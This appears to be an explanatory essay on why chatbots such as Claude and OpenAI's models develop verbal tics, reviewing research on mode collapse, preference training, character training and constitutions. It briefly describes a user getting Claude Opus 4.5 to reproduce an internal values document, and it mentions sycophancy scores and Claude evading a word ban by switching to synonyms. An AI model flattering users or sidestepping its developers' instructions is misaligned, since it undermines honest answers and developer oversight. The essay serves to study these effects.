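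A later experiment raises a question about how the goblins spread. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins, using a different system prompt for each model. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60% of answers under that prompt and 51% under others. When they used the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt instead, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate was 62 percentage points higher than under others.

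The habit also appeared outside the persona if a model had first learned it without a system prompt. When models were trained only under a persona, goblins appeared in 64% of answers under that persona and 0.4% elsewhere, averaged over three personas. With the earlier round of training, the figures were 73% and 68%. So the loop through fine-tuning data may have done more to spread OpenAI's goblins than the Nerdy reward did by itself, since it could have put them into the model's ordinary answers. This is uncertain because Zhao and colleagues ran the goblin experiments with SFT, not reinforcement learning, and on much smaller models.

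They also found a way to contain the habit. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers without a system prompt cut goblins under other prompts from 51% to 6% in the Llama model trained as a helpful assistant. The model still used goblins under the training prompt.

### Could a tic simply reflect the internet?

Juzek and Ward's study largely rules out pretraining on internet text as a sufficient explanation for the phrases that Llama 3.2 3B repeats, at least in medical abstracts. The base model rarely used the words in question. Juzek and Ward also compared the tuned model's output with the real second halves of the abstracts, the kind of matched baseline that Wu and colleagues ask for. Of the 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more than the base model, it used 813 significantly more than the human authors did. The excess therefore came from some stage after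 pretraining, though the comparison can't separate SFT from DPO.

OpenAI argues that if its models had picked up goblins from an internet trend, the mentions would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. This isn't decisive by itself, because people who write in a nerdy style may mention goblins more often, and a prompt asking for that style would then produce more of them. The audit of the reward, together with the rise in goblin mentions during training in answers without the Nerdy prompt, is better evidence.

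The other studies don't settle the question for any phrase. Sharma et al. and Bhattacharjee et al. studied agreement, while Bharadwaj et al. and Fein et al. measured how judges score text, not how often a finished chatbot uses a phrase. Even Juzek and Ward's study provides no evidence about "Certainly!", because they had GPT-4o delete comments such as "Certainly, here is ..." from the continuations before counting words. Running their comparison on Claude would require its base model, and Juzek and Ward note that Meta was the only major developer to have released both base and tuned versions at the time of their study.

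## Are Claude's tics mode collapse, and did RLHF cause them?

A tic shows that a model has come to favour one phrase, while mode collapse usually means a much broader loss of variety. RLHF may well have contributed to Claude's tics, but Anthropic has also used AI judgements and model-written examples to shape Claude's persona, and either could have produced the same phrases.

### Why training narrows a model's answers

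*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes mode collapse to typicality bias, the tendency of people who judge answers to prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better than the alternative. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have found that people come to like what they see often and tend to believe text that is easy to read.

To check for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers that responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. But two equally correct answers can still differ in quality, so some of this preference may have been for clearer writing.

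Zhang and colleagues then write the reward as an answer's true usefulness plus α (alpha) times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, so α measures the strength of the bias. They put this into the reward formula from the previous section, treating the base model as the starting model. The bias multiplies each old probability by itself raised to the power α/β. For answers that are equally useful, the result is

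P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Any positive α makes the power γ greater than 1, so answers that were already likely gain at the expense of the rest.

Suppose a model opens 50% of its answers with "Certainly!", 30% with "Sure!" and 20% with "Here is" (the numbers are invented). If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, γ is 3, so we cube each share to get 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. Dividing these by their total, 0.16, gives new shares of about 78%, 17% and 5%. "Certainly!" gains only because it was already the most common opener, not because any judge in this example likes it for its own sake.

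Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Those figures can't simply replace the 0.2 in the example, because they come from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of a whole answer.

Typicality bias could explain "Certainly!" but explains "I aim to be direct" poorly. People presumably seldom begin an answer that way, and the bias makes rare openings rarer. If the model had originally begun 15% of answers with "Here is" and 5% with "I aim to", cubing the probabilities would have cut "I aim to" to less than 0.1%. The word "nuanced" raises the same problem, since Juzek and Ward found that the base version of Llama hardly used it.

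A model can also lose variety because the reward formula amplifies majority preferences. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) calculate that if 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, a model trained at β = 0.1 will give that answer 99.9999% of the time, assuming it started out equally likely to give either. They argue that training can likewise make a model settle on one of two synonyms even when people have no strong preference between them. When they asked a small model they had trained with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor, it often gave the doctor the same name.

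In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should expect this narrowing even when training works perfectly. "KL-regularized" means that training penalizes the model for drifting from the starting model. When that penalty is weak, one answer can take almost all the probability.

GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they started with, however weak the penalty. If SFT has taught a model to write "Certainly!" nine times as often as "Here is", and the reward model scores both the same, the ratio at the optimum is still nine to one. A tic can therefore survive reinforcement learning even if no judge favoured it. Their remedy is to raise the reward for good answers that the starting model seldom gives. They report that this increased variety without reducing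 quality.

### Where the Olmo 3 models lost their variety

These arguments describe the optimum of the training objective, so they need checking against real models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from every training stage. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and stories. For each request, they sampled 16 answers and measured how much these differed in meaning.

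All the versions start from the same base model. The Think models were trained on long reasoning examples written by two other models, while the Instruct models were trained on a broader mix of sources. The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning alone, without SFT or DPO. The table gives the average change in variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
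|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed the most variety in both the Think and the Instruct models. DPO, the preference stage, removed a further 23% in the Instruct models but only 4% in the Think models. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the training data. The Think models were trained on a narrow range of examples from two teachers, so little variety was left for DPO to remove.

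The Instruct models started from the Think model after its SFT stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Their own SFT stage therefore restored some of the lost variety, and 38% was still missing afterwards. The reinforcement learning stage also differed from RLHF because it rewarded results that a program can check and had no drift penalty, so the high figure for RL-Zero doesn't refute GX-Chen and colleagues. But the study makes it hard to blame preference training alone for mode collapse.

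Some of the narrowing was also useful. On programming and mathematics tasks, part of it came from the models making fewer distinct mistakes. In story writing, the Think and Instruct models' stories resembled one another much more than the base model's did, but an AI judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

Variety in meaning fell, while variety in words and short phrases mostly held steady or rose. For stories, the score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the final Think model, while the score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The rise may be partly an artefact, because Karouzos and colleagues sampled the base model at a lower temperature (a setting for randomness) than its developers recommend, and base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures.

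A fixed opener is compatible with all of this. Sixteen stories of 300 words contain 4,800 words, and if every story opens with "Certainly!", the opener accounts for 16 of them. That would barely change a score for variety in wording. It would also barely change a score for variety in meaning, because the opener adds nothing to the plot.

### Too little variety compared with what?

A model can also be too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared four small chat models with people. They measured how similar two independent answers to the same request tend to be, and divided each model's similarity by the human similarity. The ratio is above 1 when the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, and below 1 when its answers are more varied than theirs.

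On survey questions, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did. After Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned the models on people's answers, the ratios moved toward 1 from both directions.

The same ratio can be calculated for openers. If people's openers were split 50, 30 and 20%, two people would share an opener 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). If a model's were split 78, 17 and 5%, two of its answers would share an opener 64% of the time, for a ratio of about 1.7. A researcher could calculate this for Claude without access to its base model, by collecting people's answers to the same requests. The result would apply only to openers, and the ratio for whole answers could be below 1 even if the ratio for openers were above 1.

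A model that gives the same answer by default may still be able to give others. Zhang and colleagues asked models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, for five answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. In creative writing, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Karouzos and colleagues are less optimistic about fixes after training, but they tested a different intervention. They turned off the Think models' reasoning, which restored almost none of the lost variety.

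Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found that training can also weaken a model's ability to give other answers. They trained models toward one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism versus collectivism. That side soon dominated the models' ordinary answers. With further training, the models also became worse at taking the opposite side when told to, mostly because they no longer recognised which answer expressed it. Whether phrases behave like values in this way is untested, but if they do, a stronger tic would also be harder to remove with a system prompt.

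### What Anthropic has said about the cause

In a late 2024 interview included in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, briefly explained the origin of "Certainly!". She called the habit "an artifact of training" and said Claude had picked up a tendency to start everything with the word. When told to stop, Claude would switch to another affirmation, so Askell added the other affirmations to the list of words to avoid. Anthropic then improved the training so that the habit went away, and removed the instruction.

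This explains why the ban disappeared from the prompt and confirms that Claude could avoid a banned word while keeping the underlying habit, as it later seems to have done with "honestly". But Askell didn't say which stage of training produced "Certainly!", or what Anthropic had changed.

Anthropic's later documents on style discuss results rather than causes. According to Wu and colleagues, the release page for Opus 5.5 responds to complaints about jargon and opaque phrasing. The model's system card, a report on its testing, lists an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5. These scores don't help identify the source of a phrase, because a model can repeat "honest caveat" without flattering anyone.

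### Human judges, AI judges, or both?

Part of Claude's persona comes from training that used no human judgements of answers. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes this character training, which began with Claude 3. Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of traits, and Claude generated messages relevant to those traits, such as questions about values. Claude then wrote several answers to each message and ranked them by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on the rankings, and the researchers checked the effects of the training.

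Human preferences also shaped Claude. Askell said in the interview that character training interacts with human preference data, and that Anthropic can use written principles to counter tendencies the data produced. Askell also thought the data contains many small preferences that others would miss, such as one rater's concern for semicolons. A liking for "Certainly!" could have entered the data the same way.

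By 2026 Anthropic was using AI judgements with a much longer text, Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Askell explains in *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026) that Claude reads the whole document during reinforcement learning and decides which of several answers fits it best, and that these decisions supply the reward. Claude also uses the constitution to write examples for supervised training. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement, describes Claude using it to construct many kinds of synthetic training data.

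"RLHF" is therefore too narrow a name for the process that formed Claude's persona. "Preference training" covers both human and AI judges, but still leaves out the supervised examples. Human raters may still have contributed to the tics, because Anthropic has not published data showing which judgements favoured which phrases.

In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, the blogger cmart (2026) gives a different reason to doubt that human preferences explain Claude's voice. Writers have had centuries to discover what readers like, cmart argues, and they did not end up writing like Claude. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that people like Claude's style best, but a weaker one to the idea that RLHF caused it. A rater comparing two short answers may choose differently from someone reading a book, and training can turn a slight preference into a constant habit.

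### Why would a model write "I aim to be direct"?

Askell's remarks about "Certainly!" don't cover "I aim to", so any explanation of that phrase is an inference. A judge may have rewarded answers for announcing a trait rather than showing it. In character training, Claude had to decide which answer best fitted statements such as "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Judging whether an answer is candid takes more thought than noticing that it begins "I aim to be direct".

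If this is right, an AI judge choosing between two otherwise identical answers should prefer the one with the announcement, and preference training should make the phrase more common. Removing one wording should also lead to others, because the judge would still reward the display. The later bans on "honestly" and "honest caveat" fit that prediction.

Askell described something similar with system prompts. When an early draft asked Claude to be objective, Claude talked about how objective it was. No judge was involved, so the example shows only that Claude can respond to a request for a trait by saying it has that trait. But the answers that a judge compared would then have included some of that kind.

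The timing is less helpful, because Claude 3 had already gone through character training, yet "I aim to" doesn't appear in the sparse July 2024 prompts for Opus 3 and Haiku 3. Askell said that Anthropic had since added more character training.

Alternatively, Claude may have learned the phrase from model-written examples during SFT. In that case, the phrase should already be common before preference training begins, and filtering it out of the examples should largely remove it from Claude's answers. Other companies' models should also pick it up if they train on Claude's answers. Sun and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can transfer a model's habits in this way, and cmart thinks that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, sounds like Claude because its developers trained it partly on Claude's output. That is one reader's impression, and it concerns Claude's style in general rather than this phrase.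 Copying also doesn't explain why some earlier model started using the phrase.

Claude may also be echoing its own guidelines. If so, its favourite phrases should resemble the wording of the documents used in training, and should change when Anthropic rewrites them. The traits Anthropic published in 2024 are in the first person, and one includes "try to be thoughtful", which is close to the banned "I aim to be direct while remaining thoughtful...". None of them contains "I aim to", but Anthropic published only some of the list.

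The case that Claude is echoing its constitution is stronger for "genuinely". One of the constitution's main values is to be "genuinely helpful", and Claude learned at least one version of the document very thoroughly. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) describes how a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its values. Weiss generated the text ten times and found only one difference, a missing parenthetical remark. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Askell confirmed Anthropic had used the document in training. Anthropic banned "genuinely" in the prompt for the next Opus model, about two months later.

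That sequence is suggestive, but Claude could have influenced the document instead if it helped draft it. cmart also finds that the constitution doesn't sound like Claude at all. This is evidence against the document being the source of Claude's short, punchy sentences, though Claude could still have taken individual words from it. And a constitution published in 2026 can't easily explain a phrase that Anthropic was already banning in October 2024.

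The three explanations are compatible, and one training procedure could combine them. Interconnects describes an open version of character training in which a teacher model answers in character, based on a list of traits written as "I am..." statements. Developers use its answers as the preferred ones in DPO, then do supervised fine-tuning. If the teacher turned a trait into "I aim to be direct", the phrase would start as an echo of the guidelines, become more likely through the preference data, and might then appear in the fine-tuning examples. Researchers could test for this by rewriting the traits without "I" and counting announcements such as "I aim to" after each stage. If the announcements persisted, the wording of the guidelines would be a less likely cause than the traits themselves.
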